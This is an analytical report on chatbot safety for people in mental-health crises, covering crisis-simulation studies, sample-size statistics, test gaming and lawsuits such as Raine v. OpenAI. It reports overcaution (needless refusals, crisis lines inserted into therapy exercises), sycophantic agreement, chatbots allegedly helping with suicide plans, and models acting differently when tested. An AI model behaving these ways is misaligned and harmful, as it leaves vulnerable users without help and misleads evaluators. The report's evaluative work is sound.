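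Adler ran ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. These programs label a chatbot's messages for qualities that can feed a delusion. According to Futurism, they marked more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness. Adler argued that OpenAI already had tools that could have revealed the problem.

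Adler chose the transcript because the conversation had gone badly, so it is weak evidence of how often such conversations happen. The percentages would also be more informative if compared with those for ordinary chats. A chatbot helping someone plan a garden may agree with nearly everything they say, and a classifier that flagged every such chat would be useless. Still, the classifiers didn't have to be perfect for Adler to show that an outsider could use existing software to flag a conversation for closer inspection.

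Other evidence points to OpenAI's priorities as the obstacle. After a study with MIT found troubling results among heavy users in early 2025, safety researchers at the company had the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until reports of severe harm appeared months later, according to an article carried by the MIT Media Lab. In an essay reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler puts the computing cost of a check for sycophancy at less than $10. Acting on the results would cost much more, but a company can afford the check itself.

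Adler published that essay in the *New York Times* the day after OpenAI's October report. OpenAI was preparing to allow erotica on ChatGPT, and he argued that users deserved more than the company's word that it had dealt with the mental health risks. Deepfake Watch quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published the prevalence of suicidal planning and psychosis "without comparison to rates from the past few months". The report compared old and new replies, but readers could not tell from it whether the number of users in crisis was rising or falling.

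Such a trend would be hard to interpret, because it would also depend on who was using ChatGPT and on changes to OpenAI's detector. The company could remove the effect of detector changes by running its current detector on a sample of older conversations, if it still had them. A sharp fall after 3 October would then have been better evidence that the retraining helped people than any test score.

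### When caution gets in the way of help

Making a chatbot more careful can make it worse for some of the people it is supposed to protect. In September 2025 OpenAI began automatically moving emotional messages from the user's chosen model to one designed to handle them with more care. Users of GPT-4o objected strongly, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded with an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Someone who has finally described a painful problem may well stop talking if the chatbot's manner suddenly changes. The users' anger does not prove that the switch harmed them, however, since people also like flattery that is bad for them.

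BN, Sherrill and colleagues make a more serious objection in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026). They tested four language models on two established kinds of therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, the patient deliberately relives a traumatic memory. The distress is part of the treatment, so a therapist who rushes to soothe the patient interrupts it. In cognitive restructuring, the patient identifies a distressing thought, questions it and works out a more balanced one.

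The researchers used 250 exposure scenarios and 146 restructuring exercises, with 29 more severe variants, and had three language models judge the replies. All four models tested scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient had said. At the highest severity, however, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for whether the reply was therapeutically appropriate, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. They calmed patients in the middle of an exposure, offered false reassurance, inserted crisis numbers into controlled exercises and would not challenge distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm. In the more severe restructuring exercises, one model's task completion rate fell from 92% to 71%.

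BN and colleagues blame the failures they list on safety training, which rewards a model for being agreeable and cautious regardless of the setting. The failures fit that explanation, but a model might also fail because it never properly learned the therapy. Comparing one model before and after its safety training would help separate the two causes. The judges were also language models, so the scores depend on how well they recognise good therapy.

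The setting also matters. OpenAI's sample reply to the user who feared aircraft included the kind of grounding exercise that BN and colleagues count as an error during exposure therapy. That exercise may be the right response for a frightened person alone at home, but it may undo a treatment session in which a patient has agreed to face a memory. The study is a strong objection to making every chatbot respond to distress in the same way, and a weaker one to cautious defaults in a general assistant. A regulator could let a supervised therapy product depart from those defaults once its maker had shown that it worked.

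There is some evidence that chatbots can help people in distress. BN and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, which found small short-term reductions in depression and anxiety but no substantial effect at a three-month follow-up. They also cite a 210-person trial of a chatbot called Therabot, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell significantly. These trials are better evidence of benefit than users' own reports, although they do not isolate the effect of speaking frankly, and most ChatGPT users are not in a course of treatment. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the safest chatbot always refers a distressed person to someone else.

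Developers can measure some of this drawback. OpenAI tests how often its models refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats, and reported that GPT-6 Astra did better on this than its predecessors while also handling harmful requests more safely. GPT-6 Luna, however, was harder to trick into giving harmful help than earlier models, but OpenAI noted that some of its higher scores might come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. China's testing rules limit such refusals, but a limit like this would miss many of the failures that BN and colleagues describe, such as when a chatbot gently soothes a patient at the wrong moment without refusing anything.

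### What the retraining proves about feasibility

OpenAI made its October improvements with ordinary methods. It wrote down what a good reply looked like, asked clinicians to check it, trained the model on the result and tested the model. The company kept ChatGPT on the market throughout, and another large developer would struggle to argue that it could not do the same. The improvements are useful evidence for a design-defect claim over an earlier version of ChatGPT if the safer replies were already achievable when that version was on sale.

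Evidence beyond OpenAI's own scores also supports a real improvement. The clinicians preferred the new model's replies to GPT-4o's, and the MIT Media Lab article reports that a lab there found the new model significantly better in simulated crises. It is much less clear how safe the new model was. A company could cut its failures by 65% and still fall well short of what current technology allows, and the later swings in the self-harm score suggest that OpenAI had not reached a stable limit.

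OpenAI also did not measure what happened to people afterwards. For example, its tests record whether ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but not whether anyone called it. Finding out would require following users who agreed to take part, ideally with some using the older model. But giving people in crisis a chatbot that the company believes is less safe would be hard to justify, so regulators will probably have to rely on the quality of the replies.

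They could still ask for much better evidence about those replies. OpenAI could publish the failure rate in live traffic, with its margin of error, and have independent clinicians grade a random sample. It could also keep one set of test conversations unchanged and hidden from the people who train the model. Outside researchers can write their own test conversations, but only OpenAI can sample real users' conversations. A law meant to reveal the live failure rate would have to require OpenAI to disclose it or give an auditor access to the data, with strict protection for what people in distress have told the chatbot.

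## Independent tests of chatbots in simulated crises

An outside tester can compare companies, which OpenAI's own figures don't allow. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* by testing six products with the same simulated people. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

### How the test works

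The researchers first wrote six personas: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each profile describes the person's state of mind, risk factors, way of talking and reactions to replies, and how their crisis deepens. The details come from a Singaporean study of suicides and a checklist of warning signs. All six live in Singapore, and the profiles allow for local languages and Singlish.

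Every persona has two versions. In the first, the person thinks about suicide but has no specific plan. In the second, they have a plan that includes a means or a time. Clinicians treat forming a plan as a turning point, because the person then needs urgent help and sympathetic listening is no longer enough.

Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, played the persona. It received the profile as its standing instructions, read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, because most pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth. The researchers used the public version of each product, so they tested any filters and instructions the company had added as well as the underlying model. They tested Replika, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully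 cheerleader"). They ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot, persona and stage, for a total of 960.

GPT-5.4 then graded each reply in the transcripts on whether the chatbot had recognised the danger and whether it showed any of 16 kinds of behaviour. Seven are protective, such as giving a crisis line or encouraging contact with family. The other nine are red flags, which include endorsing a plan, giving information about methods, making suicide sound peaceful, shaming the user and discouraging professional help. A reply can receive several red flags, and including a kind sentence doesn't remove any of them.

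### Results by product and stage

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average red flags per conversation, from suicidal thoughts to planning |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 12.2 to 17.9 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% | 14.8 to 19.7 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 10.6 to 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 to 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 to 18.0 |
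| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5.5 to 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 to 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 across both stages |

The differences between products grew as the danger increased. When the persona had a plan, all 60 of Grok's conversations contained at least five red flags, up from 65% at the earlier stage. GPT-5.5's share fell from 23% to 10%. In 71% of the companion apps' planning conversations, at least one reply made suicide sound attractive, helped with the plan or gave information about methods. The companion apps referred the persona to crisis help in 18% of these conversations, compared with 97% for the general assistants.

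Failure to notice the danger only partly explains these results. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still did about as badly as the companion apps. It would have passed a test that measured only whether a chatbot recognised the crisis.

The red flags are not equally grave, however. Most of GPT-5.5's flags at the earlier stage were for setting itself up as a substitute for human company, and none were for methods. Almost half of its conversations contained at least one flag, but that does not mean half were dangerous. Small differences between products also mean little. Claude had 12 bad conversations out of 120 and GPT-5.5 had 20, a gap that could easily be chance, though the gap between either of them and Grok is unlikely to be chance.

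### Whether the worse products could do better

The comparison is most damaging for Grok. It is a general assistant, like GPT-5.5 and Claude, and was tested with the same personas in the same few months, so its developer can't plausibly argue that the technology for a safer reply did not exist.

Developers of companion apps have a better defence, because their apps may run on weaker models and their users come for characters who stay in role. Liao and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the failures come from training, instructions, product design or something else. The study therefore shows a large gap but not how to close it, and a claimant alleging a design defect would still have to show that a companion app could adopt a safer design.

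Some fixes do not depend on the cause. An operator can add a classifier that displays a crisis line when it detects a plan, whichever model writes the replies. Character.AI already had a filter, but in one planning conversation it interrupted only after 18 turns of explicit talk, and the chat then continued. A company with a working filter could make it act sooner and keep the conversation from resuming as before.

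A developer could also object that earlier interruptions would drive users away. The study can't settle that, because its grader does not penalise over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused every message would receive no red flags. But coldness does not explain why the general assistants were safer, since at the earlier stage they averaged 11.3 instances of non-judgmental listening per conversation, against 6.8 for the companion apps.

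Even GPT-5.5 failed badly in one planning conversation in ten, and nothing in the results suggests that current technology can't do better.

### Whether clinicians agree with the graders

All of these figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgment. Six outside experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but the researchers did not compare the model's grades with clinicians' grades of the same conversations. Two of the six rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", the red flag that rose most in companion apps at the planning stage. The researchers revised the rubric in response to the experts' comments. Having one OpenAI model grade another may also be a conflict of interest.

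Another test, VERA-MH, has better evidence on this point. The mental health company Spring Health developed it to measure how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations using ten personas and three general-purpose models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. They judged whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. Unlike the Singaporean rubric, VERA-MH also penalizes robotic replies and needless safety questions.

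The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and about the same, 0.81, between the model grader and the clinicians' majority view. That is good enough to use the grader to compare products or to find conversations that a person should read.

VERA-MH's automated grading is less reassuring if a single missed failure matters. The four model graders caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The researchers, who also work for Spring Health, advise against using a model to grade others from its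 own family and warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

The simulated users were weaker than the grader. Clinicians found the users' situations mostly realistic but their way of talking only somewhat realistic, often because the users repeated themselves. The researchers had told some personas to be guarded about their suicidal thoughts and others to be open, but the clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. This matters because suicidal people are harder to recognise when they only hint at their thoughts. None of the personas was under 18.

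Research on everyday tasks points to a similar weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real participants and reports that the simulated users gave more positive feedback. More capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulations with 1,000 real conversations, warns that simulation can make chatbots look better than they are. Neither paper studied people in crisis, but a simulated teenager who is too cooperative would similarly make a chatbot look safer than it is.

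### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's testing arm had just finished checking ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it repeated the prompts after the launch. Human testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed the protections worked.

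The report's summary lists five failings. OpenAI disputed several of them in comments that Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports.

| Area | What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | None from more than a dozen new accounts, after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking |
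| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that psychiatrists thought necessary | Its larger data show more hotline information reaching under-18s in this period |
| Talking like a friend | It still implied preferences and feelings and offered constant company | Only a general objection that the tests did not reflect how the safeguards work |
| Study mode | Teenagers could ask for the answer or leave the study hours their parents had set | Being able to leave is intentional |
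| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 | Prediction uses several signals and can take two weeks |

OpenAI's objection about alerts is serious because an alert system that is not yet active will fail any test. The company told the testers that linking takes about three hours, and updated its help page to say so after seeing a draft of the report. The Youth AI Safety Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert, but it did not say how many. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day earlier would resolve most of the dispute. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts on the evening they become worried would get no alert for the first few hours, and until recently would not have known about the delay.

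The testers stopped too soon to tell whether OpenAI's age prediction system works. They used the adult accounts for seven days, and OpenAI says the system may need twice that long. Their result does show that a 13-year-old can spend a week on the adult version, though OpenAI says it applies some extra protections in the meantime.

OpenAI and the testers could both be right about crisis referrals. OpenAI cited an increase in hotline information shown to teenagers, which could have happened because more of them were using ChatGPT or talking about suicide. The testers kept the prompts fixed. On the 201 prompts that psychiatrists had decided in advance called for a referral, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. On those about suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT names a hotline in comparable conversations to rebut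 this.

The finding that ChatGPT missed one referral in four depends partly on what the testers counted as a referral. They counted a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource, but not advice to tell a trusted adult, which ChatGPT gave in 94% of these replies. By this measure, its success rate fell only slightly after the launch, from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts. The model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the testers could not attribute the declines to the teen version.

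Clinicians who read the replies thought much of the advice was sound. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or extreme dieting. It failed because it did not reliably connect teenagers with help, and the Youth AI Safety Institute requires 95% success at detecting clear disclosures of a crisis. The institute argues that where missing a crisis can be fatal, "vigilance rather than precision is the appropriate standard". A company could meet such a threshold by giving everyone a hotline. ChatGPT already offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that needed none.

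Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The funding evidently did not lead to a favourable rating in this case. A more practical weakness is that the testers did not measure how well they agreed with one another when scoring replies.

### Whether simulated tests predict real conversations

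For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had access to 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. All the users had agreed to share their data for research. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is meant to offer crisis help, and a separate classifier checks for signs of suicide and self-harm risk and displays a banner when it finds them. The researchers used a language model to flag conversations that showed signs of risk, then asked clinicians to read the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed. The clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. In the other three, all about self-harm, the user received none.

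The researchers report this as 3 failures in 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. Many of the 800 involved no risk, which makes the rate look lower. When the classifier had failed and only the chatbot remained, the chatbot failed in 3 of 80 cases, or almost 4%. The two safeguards together did far better, which is good evidence that even a specialised company can deliver crisis help dependably.

The team also ran four published safety tests. In one of them, Ash gave potentially harmful replies to 0.4% of the self-harm prompts. The similarity to the 0.38% from real use is a coincidence, because the test counted harmful content from the model on its own, while the audit counted missing crisis resources from the finished product with its classifier running. These figures therefore don't show whether a good test score predicts safe behaviour in use. Finding out would require giving the same product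 simulated and real conversations and grading both for the same failures.

Real users did things that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. One had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed the coded messages, but the chatbot understood them and offered help. Testing with a simulated user who states their feelings plainly would not have shown whether either safeguard could handle such a code.

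A developer can narrow the gap by building its tests from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often GPT-5 models would misbehave after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers also tried the method on public datasets to see whether outsiders could use it. Public data would probably be a poor substitute for testing how chatbots handle crises, since few people publish such conversations.

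### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians treat the p at which this chance drops to 5% as the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, and call it the 95% upper bound. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

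The last column below applies that bound to OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, assuming one conversation each.

| Conversations without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Bad conversations a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 60,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

To show that a chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. Far fewer conversations are needed to expose a dangerous chatbot. Grok failed in all 60 of its test conversations, which left no serious doubt that it was unsafe. Small independent tests are therefore much better at identifying dangerous chatbots than at certifying safe ones.

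The test also has to include enough conversations with people at risk, because a low failure rate among all users is weak evidence of how well a safeguard works for the few who need it. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, found no failures and concluded that the failure rate was below 0.5%. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. Ash handled all six successfully, but the failure rate among people at risk could still be as high as 39%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number.)

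A computer can easily run 30,000 conversations, but clinicians would need 5,000 hours to read them at ten minutes each. A model would have to grade most of them, and it makes mistakes. If it caught only 80% of failures, the tester would need about 37,500 conversations with no flags to support the same claim. If it also raised a false alarm in one conversation out of 100, clinicians would have several hundred to check.

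The formula assumes that each conversation is independent, and running one script many times breaks that assumption. In one of the published tests they repeated, Stamatis and colleagues asked each model 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated six of the questions as very high risk. GPT-5.1 answered those six directly in 13.7% of runs, but almost all of these answers were to a single question, which it answered 81 times out of 100. Without that question, the rate would have been 0.2%. Another thousand runs would have measured the model's response to the same six questions more precisely, but would not have shown how it responds to other very high-risk questions.

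Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If a tester runs each script m times, and runs of the same script have a correlation of r, then n runs count as only n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs. For example, if a tester runs 30 scripts 1,000 times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 30,000 runs count as about 60, and the upper bound is 5% instead of 0.01%. The tester cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster in particular scripts.

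A simulated user helps because it reacts to the chatbot, so each conversation takes its own course. But ten conversations with the same simulated widow still test the chatbot with only one person. A tester with a fixed budget learns more from simulating 3,000 different people once each than from simulating 30 people 100 times each.

### How tests lose their value

Anyone can download VERA-MH's personas, prompts and rubric, so a developer can train a chatbot on them. The chatbot would then do well in those conversations, but its score would no longer indicate how it responds in others. Old tests also become too easy. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the four tests that Stamatis and colleagues ran. On a third, GPT-5.2 gave potentially harmful answers to 43% of the original prompts. A company allowed to choose its own test could therefore publish a nearly perfect score for the same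 model.

Keeping the whole test secret would prevent this but would make errors harder to find. OpenAI could challenge the findings on parental alerts only because it knew how the testers had set up the accounts. A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the rubric and a few sample personas, and write new personas for each round. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so test conversations should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

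Test results can become outdated when companies update their products. Liao and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of products between May and July 2026. By the time the paper appeared in October, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Companion apps often change without a public version number, so outsiders may not know that a result is out of date. Software runs most of the test, so repeating it after each major update would take fairly little work, provided the company announced the update or gave testers access beforehand.

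## The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Independent testers can show that a chatbot is dangerous, but they cannot make its developer change it. A court can order the developer to adopt a safer design, or award damages large enough to make one the cheaper option. If courts did this reliably, legislators would have less reason to require tests. So far, American judges have mostly decided whether and where such lawsuits may proceed, and have not settled how safe a chatbot must be.

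### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. The *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025 sets out their case most fully, but no jury has yet heard its allegations.

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about his anxiety. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day with it. His parents allege that from January 2025 it discussed methods of suicide with him, and continued after he sent photographs of his injuries. They say it urged him not to leave a sign that his family might notice, offered to draft a suicide note and, on his last night, assessed his preparations.

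The Raines bring seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for wrongful death, for what Adam himself suffered, and for violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The Raines argue in part that OpenAI already had safer designs and chose not to use them.

| Safer design | The parents' evidence that OpenAI could have used it | A possible answer |
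|---|---|---|
| Refuse to discuss self-harm | OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the model to meet such requests with "I can't answer that" | A refusal may drive away someone who will talk to nobody else |
| Block the topic, as with copyrighted text | ChatGPT declines to supply the full text of a book still in copyright | A request for a book is easier to recognise than a hint of despair |
| Act on the classifier's warnings | OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence | The same software gave his final photograph a risk score of zero |
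| Test whole conversations | On self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in multi-turn tests | OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, over a year after GPT-4o's release |

The old refusal rule is weaker evidence than the parents suggest. They describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guideline they reproduce covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who says that life feels meaningless has not asked for that kind of content. The parents also give two different dates for the end of the rule, May 2024 and February 2025. If the earlier date is right, the rule ended before Adam started using ChatGPT, so its removal cannot explain why his use rose sharply in early 2025.

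The guidance that replaced the rule may hurt OpenAI more. From May 2024, OpenAI used its Model Spec to instruct the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health, but to encourage the user to seek support and to offer crisis resources. The guidance was therefore not reckless on its face, but it gave the model no clear point at which to stop.

The copyright comparison shows that OpenAI can train a model to decline a whole class of requests when it wants to, though not that it could have recognised every suicidal user. The comparison fits the part of the case where someone asks about suicide methods just after disclosing an attempt. That request is not much harder to recognise than a request for the text of a copyrighted novel, and refusing it deprives the user of nothing worthwhile.

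### Two ways to prove a design defect

California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A plaintiff can win under either, and the Raines plead both.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors judge this from their own experience. The court narrowed the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), where a driver blamed the design of her car for her ankle injuries. Ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision, so the court thought such questions needed expert testimony and the risk-benefit test.

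The Raines say a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then help him plan his death. A juror hardly needs an expert to agree. They also say consumers would not expect safety features to degrade during normal use. That claim is closer to *Soule*, because few people have a view on how a language model should behave after several hundred messages, and OpenAI could fairly argue that a jury needs technical evidence.

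Under the second test, the jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits. It considers how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. California, unusually, requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks once the claimant has proved that the design was a substantial factor in causing the injury.

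The result of the test in *Raine* depends on which design is at issue. OpenAI would struggle to name a benefit of discussing methods with a suicidal 16-year-old, and refusing to do so would have had almost no downside. It has a much better defence of a chatbot that keeps talking to someone who is merely sad. The 377 flagged messages fall between these two cases. Showing a crisis line after a false alarm does little harm, but notifying a parent can expose a child to abuse at home. The test could therefore have required OpenAI to respond to the flags by showing a crisis line but not by notifying a parent.

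The shift in the burden of proof also gives companies a reason to test. A developer that never measured how its chatbot behaves in long conversations would find it hard to prove that the design was worth the risk. But if it did measure this and the results were bad, the claimant's lawyers would show them to the jury. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer less testing, an option that a testing law would remove.

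Risk-benefit analysis is also less strict than the highest feasible standard. It lets a company reject the safest known design if that design costs too much or makes the product much worse. It also applies to the product that hurt the claimant and doesn't require the company to keep improving later ones.

### Misuse, causation and suicide

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to OpenAI, the full chat history shows that the chatbot directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

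OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. Its terms of use barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is not extraordinary for teenagers to ignore terms of use, or for distressed people to tell a chatbot about their distress. OpenAI had been training its models to respond to suicidal users since early 2023, so it evidently foresaw such users.

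Causation is a better defence. The Raines must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, which it generally was not if he would have died in the same way without it. They need not prove that it was the only cause, or that he was well before he used it. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant, but his parents can reply that he had lived with those thoughts for years before ChatGPT began discussing methods. Both sides can cite the referrals, which show that ChatGPT tried about 100 times to send him to other people, but also that it detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

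Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants such as jails and hospitals that have charge of the person. A California Supreme Court precedent, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), helps OpenAI. The parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help.

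The Raines reply that ChatGPT did more than fail to prevent a death. The pastors in *Nally* had tried to help the young man, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son practical help with his suicide. If the transcripts support that allegation, *Nally* should not defeat their claim. The distinction would be less useful to a family who complained only that a chatbot had talked with someone for weeks without suggesting a doctor.

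Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user hurts somebody else. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

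### Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether its replies are speech

Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service, a position with some precedent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, reports that courts have usually treated software as a service. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not strictly liable to readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it, because the ideas in the book were not a product, even though the book itself was. But the court accepted that an aeronautical chart, which a pilot uses like an instrument, could be a product, and suggested that software might be one too.

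An important ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, which makes Character.AI, in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reports that Conway also allowed Garcia to pursue claims against Google for its role in developing the technology.

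Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The lack of an age check is plainly a defect in the app, while a single cruel sentence looks more like expression. Sycophancy is hard to classify, because the developer trained it into the model but it appears only in what the model writes. In *Raine*, the default memory setting, the failure to act on warnings and a general instruction never to leave the conversation are all matters of design. The parents' case becomes weaker the more it depends on the particular wording of ChatGPT's replies.

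The company's other main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Another judge could well hold that it is. People read the replies for their meaning, and a rule that no chatbot output is speech would let a government ban chatbots from criticising it.

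Even if the replies are speech, some claims would survive. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the case of a man who had gone online to urge strangers to kill themselves, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one, including by words. Courts elsewhere need not follow that ruling. If they did, the Raines' allegation of practical help would be more likely to survive than an allegation that a chatbot was bleak or fatalistic.

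Companies can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why a social network can usually escape liability for its users' posts. But ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, and the statute does not protect anyone who helped create the content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect text generated by AI. His remark is not binding, but the statute's wording supports it. The defence would be stronger where a chatbot merely quotes a web page.

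### What claimants lose if they can only prove negligence

A claimant can win without persuading a court that software is a product, as the social media case *K.G.M. v. Meta* showed. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge overseeing the California litigation, ruled that strict product liability did not fit social media platforms but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $6 million to the claimant, a young woman who had used the platforms since childhood.

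To prove negligence, the Raines would rely on what OpenAI knew and did, whereas a product liability claim concerns the product itself. They allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by one day, that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If a jury believed this, it could find OpenAI careless without deciding what an ideal chatbot would have said.

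The choice also affects what evidence a jury may hear. California does not allow a claimant to use a later safety improvement as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make one. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. So if ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could show a jury OpenAI's October 2025 retraining as evidence that the earlier version was defective. If they can claim only negligence, they could use it only for narrower purposes, such as rebutting a claim that a safer version was impossible.

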